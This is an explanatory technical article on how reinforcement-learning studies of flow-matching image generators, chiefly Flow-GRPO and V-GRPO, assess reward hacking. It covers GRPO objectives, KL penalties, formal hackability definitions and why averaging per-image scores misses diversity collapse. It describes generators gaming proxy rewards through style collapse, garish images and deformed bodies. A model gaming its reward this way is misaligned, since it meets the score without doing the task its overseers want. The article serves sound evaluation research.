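# How studies of reinforcement-learned flow image generators measure diversity and reward hacking

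## How image generators are trained on a reward, and what reward hacking means

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, so that its pictures resemble the images in it. Many then train it again by reinforcement learning. The generator makes images, an automatic scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and the training procedure changes the generator so that high-scoring images become more likely.

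*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) brought this second stage to flow-matching models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. Reward hacking happens when the score goes up while the pictures get worse or more alike. *Flow-GRPO* reported that "very little reward hacking occurred", and later papers on the same kind of training often make a similar claim. The score alone cannot reveal reward hacking, so the strength of such a claim depends on what else the paper measured.

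### From noise to an image

Flow matching starts from a simple mixture. Take an image $x_0$ and an array of random noise $x_1$ of the same size, and blend them in proportion $t$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

At $t=0$ the blend is the image, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The blend changes with $t$ at the constant rate $x_1 - x_0$, its velocity. During training the network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the prompt, and outputs an estimate $v_\theta(x_t,t)$ of that velocity. Training minimizes the squared distance between the estimate and the true velocity, averaged over many images, noise samples and values of $t$. Many pairs of image and noise can produce the same blend, so the best estimate is the average of their velocities. The trained network therefore defines a velocity field, which gives a direction in which to move each partly noisy image.

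To make a new picture, the program draws fresh noise, computes the velocity, takes a small step back towards $t=0$, and repeats. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) takes 40 such steps by default. SD3.5-M and FLUX.1-dev are the two usual base models in this research, meaning the generators before reinforcement learning. Only the starting noise is random, so the same prompt with the same seed, the number that fixes the noise, always gives the same image. Different seeds give different images, and the generator's within-prompt diversity is how much those images differ.

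### Reinforcing the better images

Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that other researchers had developed for language models. For each prompt $c$ the generator makes a group of $G$ images, 24 in their experiments. The sampler adds a little random noise at every step, so that the images in a group differ and each step has a probability that training can raise or lower. The scorer then gives each finished image a reward $R$, and the program converts the rewards into advantages:

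$$\hat{A}^i = \frac{R(x_0^i, c) - \text{mean}\big(\{R(x_0^j, c)\}_{j=1}^G\big)}{\text{std}\big(\{R(x_0^j, c)\}_{j=1}^G\big)}$$

Suppose four images score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the steps that led to the first two images more likely and those that led to the other two less likely. If the scores were instead 0.51, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50, the advantages would be the same. By this formula, a difference too small to see can affect training as much as the difference between a right picture and a wrong one. This seems most likely to matter in long runs, once most images in a group have similar scores.

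Training maximizes an objective that averages one expression over the prompts $c$, the $G$ images $i$ for each prompt and the $T$ steps $t$ of each image:

$$\mathcal{J} = \text{mean}_{\,c,\,i,\,t}\Big[\min\big(\hat{A}^i\, r_t^i,\ \hat{A}^i\, \text{clip}(r_t^i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

The generator $\pi_\theta$ is treated as a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each next step. The ratio $r_t^i$ compares a step's probability under the updated generator with its probability under the version that made the images. Raising $r_t^i$ for an image with a positive advantage raises the objective, but clipping removes any gain from moving the ratio more than $\varepsilon$ away from 1 in one update. $T$ is the number of steps per image, which Liu and colleagues cut to 10 during training to save time.

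The last term, the KL penalty, penalizes the generator for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the base model. Each step follows a Gaussian distribution, so the penalty reduces to the squared distance between the two models' velocity fields, times a factor that depends on the time, the step size and the noise level. Liu and colleagues set the penalty's weight $\beta$ to 0.04 when the reward concerned objects or written text and to 0.01 when it was a learned preference score.

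The penalty treats an improvement and a defect alike, since any departure costs something. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give the distribution of images that is optimal under a KL-penalized reward $\tilde{R}$:

$$p^*(x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\; e^{\tilde{R}(x)/\beta}$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to". If two images are equally likely under the reference model, a reward gap of $\beta$ makes the better-scoring one about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a gap of $5\beta$ makes it about 148 times as likely. (GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so the values 0.04 and 0.01 do not go into this formula directly.) As $\beta$ shrinks, the top-scoring images crowd out the rest. The reward does nothing to stop this, because the scorer looks at one image at a time, and the average reward does not fall when all 24 images in a group are the same.

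### Rules and learned preferences

The reward in these experiments is a proxy reward: an automatic score that stands in for what people want. Some proxies are rules. GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects, has six tasks: single objects, pairs of objects, counting, colors, positions, and the binding of attributes to the right object. An object detector finds the objects in the picture and their colors, and a rule turns its output into a reward. For counting, Liu and colleagues used

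$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

so that three giraffes where the prompt specifies four earn 0.75. For position and color, the right number of objects earns part of the reward, and the right position or color earns the remainder.

The text-rendering reward is similar. Each prompt describes a sign with an exact phrase on it, and the reward is $\max(1 - N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\, 0)$, where $N_e$ is the minimum number of character edits needed to turn the rendered text into the requested text and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text. If the requested text is OPEN and the sign reads OPEM, the reward is 0.75.

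Rules of this kind are hard to dispute on what they check, but they check very little about an image. An image of four giraffes against a smeared background earns the same reward as a fine photograph of four giraffes. The detector is also a trained network that can make mistakes, so an image gets the full reward if the detector wrongly finds that it satisfies the rule.

Learned preference rewards, such as PickScore, which Liu and colleagues used, cover more. To build PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, set up a web application in which people typed their own prompts, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The researchers used these choices to fine-tune CLIP, a network that turns texts and images into vectors and gives similar vectors to a text and an image that belong together. An image's score is the inner product of its vector with the prompt's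 vector, times a constant. Fine-tuning adjusts the network until the image that the user chose tends to get the higher score.

He and colleagues point out that such rewards are accurate only for images like those in their training data. PickScore's training images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL, all older than SD3.5-M. Reinforcement learning then moves the generator further from those training images, towards whatever scores highest, and nothing keeps its output similar to the images people judged.

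### When a proxy counts as hackable

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They showed that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant. Practically every scorer therefore counts as hackable, so the definition cannot separate a useful proxy from a bad one.

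Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tied the definition to a base policy instead. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy, and $J(\pi, R)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns. Their first condition is that the proxy correlates positively with the true reward over the base policy's own behavior. This excludes cases such as $\tilde{R} = -R$, where maximizing the "proxy" is of course harmful but nobody would have chosen it as a proxy. A proxy that meets this condition is hackable if

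$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \tilde{R})$$

that is, if some policy that maximizes the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. Their example is a traffic simulator. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes, because under ordinary human driving the two go together. When the researchers optimized a few automated cars for average speed, those cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic ran freely, and the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

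He et al. apply the same inequality to image generators, with the reference model in place of the base policy and without the correlation condition. Taken literally, hackability concerns policies that fully maximize the proxy, whereas a real run stops well before that. A run that ends with a higher true reward than the reference model therefore does not show that the proxy is safe to optimize for longer. The threshold is also lenient, since a generator can improve, lose most of its improvement to further training, and still end above the reference model.

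The third consequence is that if the true reward scores one image at a time, even a complete loss of variety never counts as hacking. $J$ is an average over single outcomes, so a generator that answers each prompt with one excellent picture, whatever the seed, does very well on it. He and colleagues nonetheless list collapsing diversity among the symptoms of reward hacking, and Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as a rise in reward while image quality or diversity declines. This wider meaning is more useful for image generators, but the inequality captures it only if the true reward applies to whole sets of images.

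The definition does help to explain why a penalty for leaving the base model should work at all. The proxy earned its trust on the base model's images, and the correlation may fail elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, for a proxy with correlation $r$ and a policy that produces only outcomes the base policy could also produce,

$$\Delta \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde{\Delta} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

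where $\Delta$ is the policy's gain over the base policy in true reward and $\tilde{\Delta}$ its gain in proxy reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The gain in true reward is at least the gain in proxy reward minus a charge for distance, with a positive factor in front, and the charge shrinks as the correlation approaches 1. The distance here is the $\chi^2$ divergence, which grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy favors outcomes that were rare under the base policy. The KL penalty in GRPO is a relative of this term and does not carry the same guarantee.

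### Why every test uses a substitute

A program can add up commute times in a traffic simulator, but the true reward for a picture is whatever people want from it, which no instrument can measure directly. Laidlaw and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested their definition on a language model, so they used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as a stand-in for the true reward. The language model optimized without a KL penalty scored 9.16 on the larger model, below the base policy's 16.37, which is reward hacking by their definition. Training with a KL penalty scored 16.81. In their other environments, they also trained on the true reward to find the best attainable score. They did not do this with the larger reward model because they found that enough optimization could hack it too.

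Asking people directly is better, though people disagree. In the Pick-a-Pic data, annotators who tried to predict which image a user had chosen scored 68.0%, where random guessing scores 56.8% (ties earn half credit). PickScore scored 70.5%. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that two annotators agreed on 78.1% of the pairs in its test set. Agreement was much higher when the images differed more in quality, at 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against the much weaker GLIDE and 65.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against its predecessor 1.4. A fine-tuned generator and its base model are also closely related, so human judgments between them may well be noisy. People may not all share one preference either. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes fitting a separate reward to each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users.

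The usual substitute is therefore one or more other scorers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had annotators rate images for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank them, and trained a scorer on the rankings. More recent scorers adapt language models that accept images as input. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, built one for both images and video. You, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores*, built DeQA, which rates technical quality. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced an older metric for image captions that uses no human ratings. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) gives its formula as $2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v), 0)$, where $c$ and $v$ are the CLIP vectors of the text and the image.

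| Scorer | Underlying network | Training data | What it is meant to measure | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP-H, fine-tuned | 583,747 choices by users of a web application | Which image a user would choose for a prompt | Kirstain and colleagues |
| HPSv2.1 | CLIP ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | 645,090 comparisons by hired annotators (version 2) | Which image people prefer for a prompt | Wu and colleagues |
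| ImageReward | BLIP, an image-and-text network | Most of 136,892 ranked pairs | Preference, including prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness | Xu and colleagues |
| UnifiedReward | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | About 236,000 judged samples of image and video tasks | Overall quality and prompt match | Wang and colleagues |
| LAION Aesthetic | Small regressor on CLIP-L vectors | Ratings of photographs and of generated images | Visual appeal, without reference to the prompt | Wu and colleagues; Kirstain and colleagues |
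| DeQA | mPLUG-Owl2 | Quality ratings of photographs, some artificially distorted | Technical quality from 1 to 5, without reference to the prompt | You and colleagues |
| CLIPScore | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million image-caption pairs from the web | Match between image and text | *CLIPScore* |

The HPSv2.1 row gives figures for version 2, because 2.1 is a later release of the same scorer.

The seven scorers are not fully independent. Four are versions of CLIP or built directly on it, and DeQA's image encoder also began as a CLIP network, so these scorers may miss the same flaws in an image. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) groups rewards by purpose into human preference, composition (whether the right objects are present and in place), and scores from multimodal language models. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward are all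 meant to measure human preference.

None of these reward models is very accurate at predicting which of two images a person will prefer. On one public benchmark of human choices, excluding ties, Wang and colleagues report accuracies of 65.0% for ImageReward, 67.2% for PickScore, 68.4% for HPSv2 and 70.9% for UnifiedReward. Averaging over many images gives steadier scores but does not remove an error that all the images share.

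The aesthetic predictor doesn't see the prompt, yet it picked the preferred image 76.8% of the time on Wu and colleagues' test set, ahead of ImageReward at 74.0%. On Pick-a-Pic it did no better than chance. This is probably because Wu and colleagues compared nine very different generators, so the better-looking image usually won, whereas Pick-a-Pic users compared images of more similar quality. If a proxy and a second scorer both respond mainly to looks, their scores will rise together whether or not the images still follow their prompts.

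DeQA was never trained on generated images. Its training data cover blur, noise and similar damage, so it may miss a flaw such as an extra finger in sharp focus. Its scores do, however, correlate at about 0.8 with human ratings on one set of generated images.

Researchers use these scorers and other tools to look for reward hacking. They apply held-out scorers, which were not used in training, and treat a fall in those scores while the proxy rises as a warning. They compute quality scores on prompts unrelated to the training task, most often the 200 prompts of DrawBench, a set that Wu and colleagues considered too small for stable evaluation. To measure diversity, they convert images into vectors and compute the distances between them, either for one prompt with many seeds or across different prompts. They also inspect the images themselves or pay people to compare them. People can catch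 faults that no scorer covers, but only in the images they have time to view.

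## Flow-GRPO: the evidence for "very little reward hacking"

In the published abstract of *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues explain that "very little reward hacking" means the rewards rose without an "appreciable" loss of image quality or diversity. The paper offers a good deal of numerical evidence about quality, but only sample images as evidence about diversity.

The statement also applies only to the models trained with a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues trained a generator on each of three rewards, once with the penalty and once without it, and the paper documents how the runs without it visibly went wrong. Comparing the two kinds of run is especially useful because the base model and the reward are the same in both.

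### Gains on the trained tasks

The three rewards were the GenEval rules, the text-rendering rule and PickScore. With the KL penalty, the GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, the accuracy of rendered text from 0.59 to 0.92, and the average PickScore on test prompts from 21.72 to 23.31. Some of the largest gains came on tasks where SD3.5-M had been weakest, such as GenEval's position task (0.24 to 0.99) and counting task (0.50 to 0.95).

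These are the scores that training maximized, so a generator that had learned to trick the object detector would reach 0.95 as well.

Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether the skills carried over to new cases. They trained a model on prompts about 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 other kinds, where the base model scored 0.64 and the trained model 0.90. They also trained a model to draw two, three or four objects. On prompts for five or six objects, the base model scored 0.13 and the trained model 0.48. On prompts for twelve, they scored 0.02 and 0.12. A generator that had only memorized what satisfies the detector for particular words would not improve on words that were not in its training prompts, so these results are fairly good evidence of a general skill. They are weaker evidence against tricks that raise the detector's score whatever the object is, because the same kind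 of detector scored the tests.

T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark for composition, helps with this problem because it has its own prompts and relies largely on other models to check the images. The GenEval-trained generator's score there rose from 0.29 to 0.54 for the relative position of objects and from 0.59 to 0.68 for their number. Its score for giving objects the right texture fell from 0.73 to 0.72, but GenEval has no texture task, so training did not reward improvement there. The gains in position and counting therefore look real. The remaining question is whether the images got worse in other ways.

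### Quality on unrelated prompts

To check for damage outside the trained task, Liu and colleagues generated images for the DrawBench prompts and scored them with five models: the aesthetic predictor, DeQA, ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward. The table below shows the main results, with the score on the trained task in the third column.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Trained task | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
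|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SD3.5-M) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
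| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

The two GenEval rows are the strongest evidence for the paper's claim. Both generators reach 0.95 on the trained task, so their rewards don't distinguish them. Without the penalty, all five DrawBench scores fall, and DeQA drops from 4.07 to 2.77 on a 1-to-5 scale. With the penalty, DeQA is 4.01, so the penalty prevented about 95% of the loss in technical quality without lowering the final GenEval score. The text-rendering runs follow the same pattern, with a smaller loss and a difference of 0.01 in accuracy.

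These scores are also persuasive because they have little to do with the GenEval training reward, which comes from an object detector and some arithmetic. None of the five quality models took part in the training, and all five moved the same way when the penalty was absent. They can clearly detect the kind of damage that GenEval training does, though a generator could in principle have degraded in a way that none of them detects. Whether such scorers detect deformed bodies is a separate question.

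With the penalty, the GenEval-trained model still scores slightly below the base model on two metrics, by 0.14 on the aesthetic score and 0.06 on DeQA, but it scores higher on the other three. The inequality of Laidlaw and colleagues would count this run as reward hacking if DeQA stood in for the true reward, and as an improvement if ImageReward did. DrawBench has only 200 prompts, and a difference of 0.06 may well be noise, so "very little" and "appreciable" seem fair words for these two tasks.

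### A collapse that the scores did not register

Liu and colleagues report that the generator trained on PickScore without the penalty collapsed. Its images took on a single style, and different seeds produced nearly identical pictures for a given prompt. All five of its DrawBench scores were nonetheless higher than the base model's, with the aesthetic score up from 5.39 to 6.15 and ImageReward up from 0.87 to 1.24.

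The PickScore run with the penalty scores almost the same as the collapsed run without it. It is slightly ahead on DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, and slightly behind on PickScore and the aesthetic score, where the gap is largest. A reader could not tell from these ten scores which generator had lost its variety, and might reasonably guess wrong.

Liu and colleagues observed the collapse by looking at images generated from the same prompt with several seeds. To show that the penalty prevents it, they likewise present sample images from the penalized run that differ from seed to seed. These samples are evidence against a complete collapse, which is easy to see, but they are much weaker evidence against a partial loss of diversity. If a generator's images became a third less varied, a few rows of samples would probably still look varied.

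### Why averages of this kind miss a loss of variety

The failure follows from the arithmetic and would occur with better scorers too. Suppose that a generator makes $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for one prompt, and that a scorer gives each image a score $s(x_i)$. The reported figure is the average

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i)$$

Now take a single image $x^*$ whose score happens to equal $\bar{s}$, and replace all $n$ images with copies of it. The new average is

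$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x^*) = s(x^*) = \bar{s}$$

so it has not changed, although all the variety has gone. Four different pictures of a cat that score 5.2, 5.3, 5.5 and 5.6 have an average of 5.4, and so do four copies of one picture that scores 5.4. The proof uses no property of the scorer except that it scores each image separately. It therefore holds for a perfectly accurate scorer, and even for a human rater who sees one image at a time.

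A collapse can also raise the average. At least one of the original images must score at least $\bar{s}$, and a generator that repeats the best of them gets 5.6 in the example instead of 5.4. Reinforcement learning pushes generators in this direction. We would therefore expect held-out scores to rise whether the generator has become better at everything or has found a good picture for each prompt and stopped making others.

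One might hope that several scorers together would do better, since a single image is unlikely to match five averages at once. They hardly do. Let $x_{ij}$ be the $j$-th image that the original generator makes for prompt $i$, with 200 prompts and five scorers $s_1, \dots, s_5$ whose reported averages are $\bar{s}_1, \dots, \bar{s}_5$. Consider a second generator that produces the same images with different probabilities $w_{ij} \ge 0$. It has the same expected averages if

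$$\sum_j w_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ for each prompt } i, \qquad \frac{1}{200}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\, s_k(x_{ij}) = \bar{s}_k \ \text{ for each scorer } k$$

These are 200 + 5 = 205 linear equations. They have at least one solution, the original one, in which every image of a prompt is equally likely. A standard theorem of linear programming then guarantees a solution with no more nonzero probabilities than equations, so at most 205 images remain in use. Each prompt needs at least one image, so at most five prompts keep more than one, and at least 195 produce the same picture for every seed. All five averages are unchanged. With twenty scorers, at least 180 of the 200 prompts could still collapse to a single image.

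The same reasoning applies to across-prompt homogenization, in which images for different prompts come to share a style or a face. An image's score depends only on that image and its prompt, so resembling the images for other prompts doesn't in itself change the score. A scorer that takes the prompt into account may give lower scores when the shared style suits a prompt badly, as when a prompt for a faded photograph produces a glossy digital painting, but most prompts leave the style open.

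To detect a loss of variety, a measurement has to take at least two images together. The simplest is the average distance between pairs of images for the same prompt,

$$D = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

where $d$ is a distance between the vectors that a feature encoder produces for the two images. Copies have a distance of zero, so $D$ falls to zero in a full collapse whatever the scores do. *Flow-GRPO* reports no figure of this kind. Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, did report a diversity score when they compared versions of a different training method. The version with the highest PickScore, 23.45, had the lowest diversity, 0.260, while the full method reached 23.10 and 0.297.

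### How independent the other scorers are

The DrawBench scores don't measure variety, and they are weaker evidence about quality in the PickScore runs than in the other two sets of runs, because training maximized PickScore, one of the five scorers. The other four were held out, but Liu and colleagues concede that they overlap with the training reward, perhaps because of how the scorers were developed.

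Each of the four scorers resembles the reward, PickScore, in either its underlying network or the kind of judgment it was trained on. The aesthetic predictor and DeQA, like PickScore, are built on CLIP, so if a flaw barely changes an image's CLIP vector, all three may fail to detect it. ImageReward and UnifiedReward are built on other networks, but their training data, like PickScore's, consist largely of judgments about generated images. If people who compare such images quickly tend to favor saturated colors and dramatic light, scorers trained on their judgments will also give those features higher scores.

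Shared errors reduce what a count of scorers is worth. Suppose that each of $m$ scorers misjudges the change in quality by an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two scorers have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)}{m}$$

Averaging four scorers with independent errors would cut the error variance to a quarter of a single scorer's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, a value chosen only for illustration, the variance is still 62.5% of a single scorer's, and it stays above half however many similar scorers are added. Errors also shared with PickScore are worse, because training favours images that PickScore overrates. Scorers similar to PickScore will tend to overrate those images too, which biases the average upwards.

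The best check is a different kind of measurement, and a later study of another training method includes one. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the released Flow-GRPO models on eight measures, including some that Liu and colleagues had not reported for the PickScore run. The released PickScore model is evidently the one with the KL penalty, since its DrawBench scores nearly match that row of the table above (23.50 for PickScore and 5.90 for the aesthetic score).

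It scored well above the base model on preference and visual appeal, with ImageReward rising from 0.85 to 1.29 and HPSv2.1 from 0.279 to 0.316. The accuracy of rendered text also improved, from 0.59 to 0.68. But its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.54, and CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell slightly, from 0.285 to 0.280.

The fall in GenEval is probably more than noise. The benchmark has 553 prompts, and even if all the images for a prompt succeeded or failed together, the standard error of each score would be only about 0.02. The model that people would apparently prefer had become worse at drawing the right objects in the right number and place. Whether this is reward hacking depends on what one takes the true aim to be, but it is a loss for someone who wants images that follow the prompt. None of the five DrawBench scores reflected this decline, even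 though three of them (PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward) take the prompt into account.

### How far the claim reaches

Liu and colleagues word their claim fairly carefully and provide most of what a critic needs. They include the failed runs, describe the collapse plainly and acknowledge the overlap among scorers. In the limitations section, they add that reward hacking still occurs occasionally on certain prompts, even with the KL penalty. They are less cautious in the slides for their conference talk, where they write that KL divergence "can effectively prevent reward hacking" without mentioning the exceptions.

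Liu and colleagues also had to tune the penalty's weight $\beta$ by task, using 0.01 for PickScore and 0.04 for the other tasks. Since GRPO gives the rewards in every group the same spread, these weights should be roughly comparable, which makes the penalty about four times weaker in the PickScore run, where variety was most at risk. A weak penalty is understandable there, since a generator cannot move towards what people prefer while it stays close to the base model, but the evidence is about settings that the researchers had already found to work. Anyone who trains on a new reward, or for much longer, has to find a suitable weight again. If they judge it by average DrawBench scores alone, $\beta = 0$ would look about as good as 0.01, based on the PickScore rows.

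The evidence supports "very little reward hacking" quite well on quality for the GenEval and text-rendering runs. For the PickScore run, it shows only that preference scores rose, technical quality held up, and the model avoided the complete collapse of the unpenalized run. The evidence does not establish whether diversity declined appreciably in any of the penalized runs.

### The same protocol in later studies

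Later papers reused the DrawBench evaluation with changes. Zheng and colleagues dropped DeQA, whose score had fallen furthest when GenEval training went wrong, and added HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore. They also trained one model on five rewards at once, which left fewer scorers to check it for reward hacking.

*V-GRPO* (Tang et al., 2026) followed this version of the protocol closely. Its method is a faster way of applying GRPO to image generators. It adds fresh noise to the finished image and measures how well the network can remove it, instead of computing the probability of each step from noise to image. A smaller error suggests that the generator is more likely to make that image. Training on SD3.5-M had five stages. All five used three preference-type rewards (HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIPScore), the second and fourth added GenEval, and the fifth added text rendering. A second experiment trained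 FLUX.1-dev on four rewards. The table below shows which measures remained independent of training.

| Measure | Liu and colleagues, PickScore run | V-GRPO on SD3.5-M | V-GRPO on FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Training reward | Training reward | Training reward |
| HPSv2.1 | Not reported | Training reward | Training reward |
| CLIPScore | Not reported | Training reward | Not reported |
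| ImageReward | Held out | Held out | Training reward |
| UnifiedReward | Held out | Held out | Training reward |
| Aesthetic | Held out | Held out | Not reported |
| DeQA | Held out | Not reported | Not reported |
| GenEval, text rendering | Not reported | Training rewards | Not reported |
| Any diversity measure | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

On SD3.5-M, scores rose on all three scorers that were still held out: the aesthetic score from 5.36 to 6.02, ImageReward from 0.85 to 1.52, and UnifiedReward from 3.03 to 3.43. (The paper's appendix lists CLIPScore both as a held-out measure and as a reward used from the first stage on.) Of the three, ImageReward is the most closely related to the training rewards, since HPSv2.1 and PickScore also predict which image people prefer. Training on several rewards can limit reward hacking, because a picture that exploits a quirk of PickScore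 gains less if HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore do not share the quirk. With GenEval among the rewards, a decline in composition like that in the released Flow-GRPO model would also lower the reward. The final V-GRPO model scored 0.91 on GenEval. But each of these rewards applies to one image at a time, so adding more of them does not protect variety.

For FLUX.1-dev, Tang and colleagues trained on HPSv2.1, PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward and reported scores from the same four, with no held-out scorer. ImageReward, for example, rose from 1.088 to as much as 1.749. These gains show that the method optimizes its rewards well, which was the point of the comparison, but they provide almost no information about reward hacking.

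The evaluation on FLUX.1-dev also used a precaution from earlier work. The trained model ran the first 80% of the denoising steps, and the original base model ran the rest. Tang and colleagues say this was done to mitigate reward hacking. The last steps mainly settle fine detail, so the base model can probably clean up odd textures from training, but it can do much less about layout or overall style, which are largely fixed by then. The reported scores are for the two models combined, and the trained model on its own might look worse.

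The claim in *Flow-GRPO* depends on a KL penalty that measures distance from a fixed reference, the base model. The penalty in *V-GRPO* measures distance from the version of the generator that made the current batch of images, and that version is replaced at every iteration. This limits how fast the generator changes but not how far it can eventually move from the base model, so the reassurance that Liu and colleagues drew from their penalty does not carry over to *V-GRPO*. Tang and colleagues used their penalty only in the fifth stage on SD3.5-M, to keep skills from earlier stages while the generator learned to render text. It helped, and GenEval ended at 0.91, compared with 0.87 under another method of limiting the updates.

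The number of training updates is a poor guide to how much a generator has changed. On SD3.5-M, V-GRPO needed 580 updates, while the DiffusionNFT model was trained for about 1,700 and the Flow-GRPO PickScore model for about 4,000. Saini and colleagues measured how far the images of several trained models were from the base model's images for the same prompt and noise. The distance was 0.313 for the Flow-GRPO model and 0.538 for the DiffusionNFT model, which had fewer than half as many updates. Their own method reached 0.313 in 100 updates. This distance does not measure harm, because improving an image also changes it.

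Whether training appears to improve image quality also depends on the baseline. Most users run SD3.5-M with classifier-free guidance, which computes the velocity with and without the prompt at every step and then exaggerates the difference. *DiffusionNFT* and *V-GRPO* switch guidance off and rely on training to make up for it. The base model scores −0.58 on ImageReward without guidance and 0.85 with it. When Tang and colleagues trained on GenEval alone, the resulting model scored 0.97 on GenEval and 0.35 on ImageReward. That is a large gain in quality over the unguided model that training started from, but a large loss compared with the guided model, about the same size as the loss in Liu and colleagues' unpenalized GenEval run. Tang and colleagues report both baselines, so readers can make either comparison.

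The protocol was still in use in October 2026. *DiffusionRVGE* (2026) follows the settings of *DiffusionNFT*, with 200 DrawBench prompts, five images per prompt, and six scorers that each rate one image at a time. These images are enough to compute within-prompt diversity, $D$. The only extra work would be to run them through a feature encoder and compare the ten pairs for each prompt.

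## Testing whether the scoring models notice deformed images

The quality scores in *Flow-GRPO* fell sharply when training damaged the pictures as a whole. But an image can be sharp, attractive and true to its prompt and still show a person with three arms. Hong and colleagues tested whether the usual scoring models respond to such deformities. They trained a generator on several rewards while tracking other scores, then scored matched pairs of clean and deformed images.

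### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, which builds an image as a sequence of small coded pieces and predicts each piece from the earlier ones. They trained it for about 3,000 steps under each of four rewards: HPS, a preference scorer; Grounding DINO (GDino), an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and HPS plus GDino.

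They tracked eight scores along the way: HPS, GDino, ORM, the aesthetic predictor, PickScore, DeQA, UnifiedReward and VQAScore, another measure of prompt match.

| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic | GDino, ORM | Saturated color, dramatic light, rich backgrounds |
| GDino | GDino | HPS, aesthetic, DeQA | Simple scenes centered on the objects |
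| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic, DeQA | Simple scenes centered on the objects |
| HPS + GDino | Moderate, steadier gains | No clear pattern | Still saturated and unrealistic |

PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. The scores that indicated a problem were mostly those that give high marks to different kinds of images than the reward does. The aesthetic score fell when GDino training produced plain scenes, but during HPS training it rose along with HPS while the colors became garish, so it would have been a poor check on that training.

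The HPS curve stops at step 1,200 because the run's scores began to collapse soon afterwards. Each curve also covers only one category of prompt, according to the panel labels on the conference poster by Hong and colleagues. For instance, the DeQA curve comes from prompts about spatial relations and the HPS curve from prompts about objects.

### Deformities under every reward

Hong and colleagues inspected the images and found structural faults under all four rewards, such as tennis rackets with impossible shapes, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. They describe this as a universal form of reward hacking, in which the generator exploits the rewards' failure to penalize such faults.

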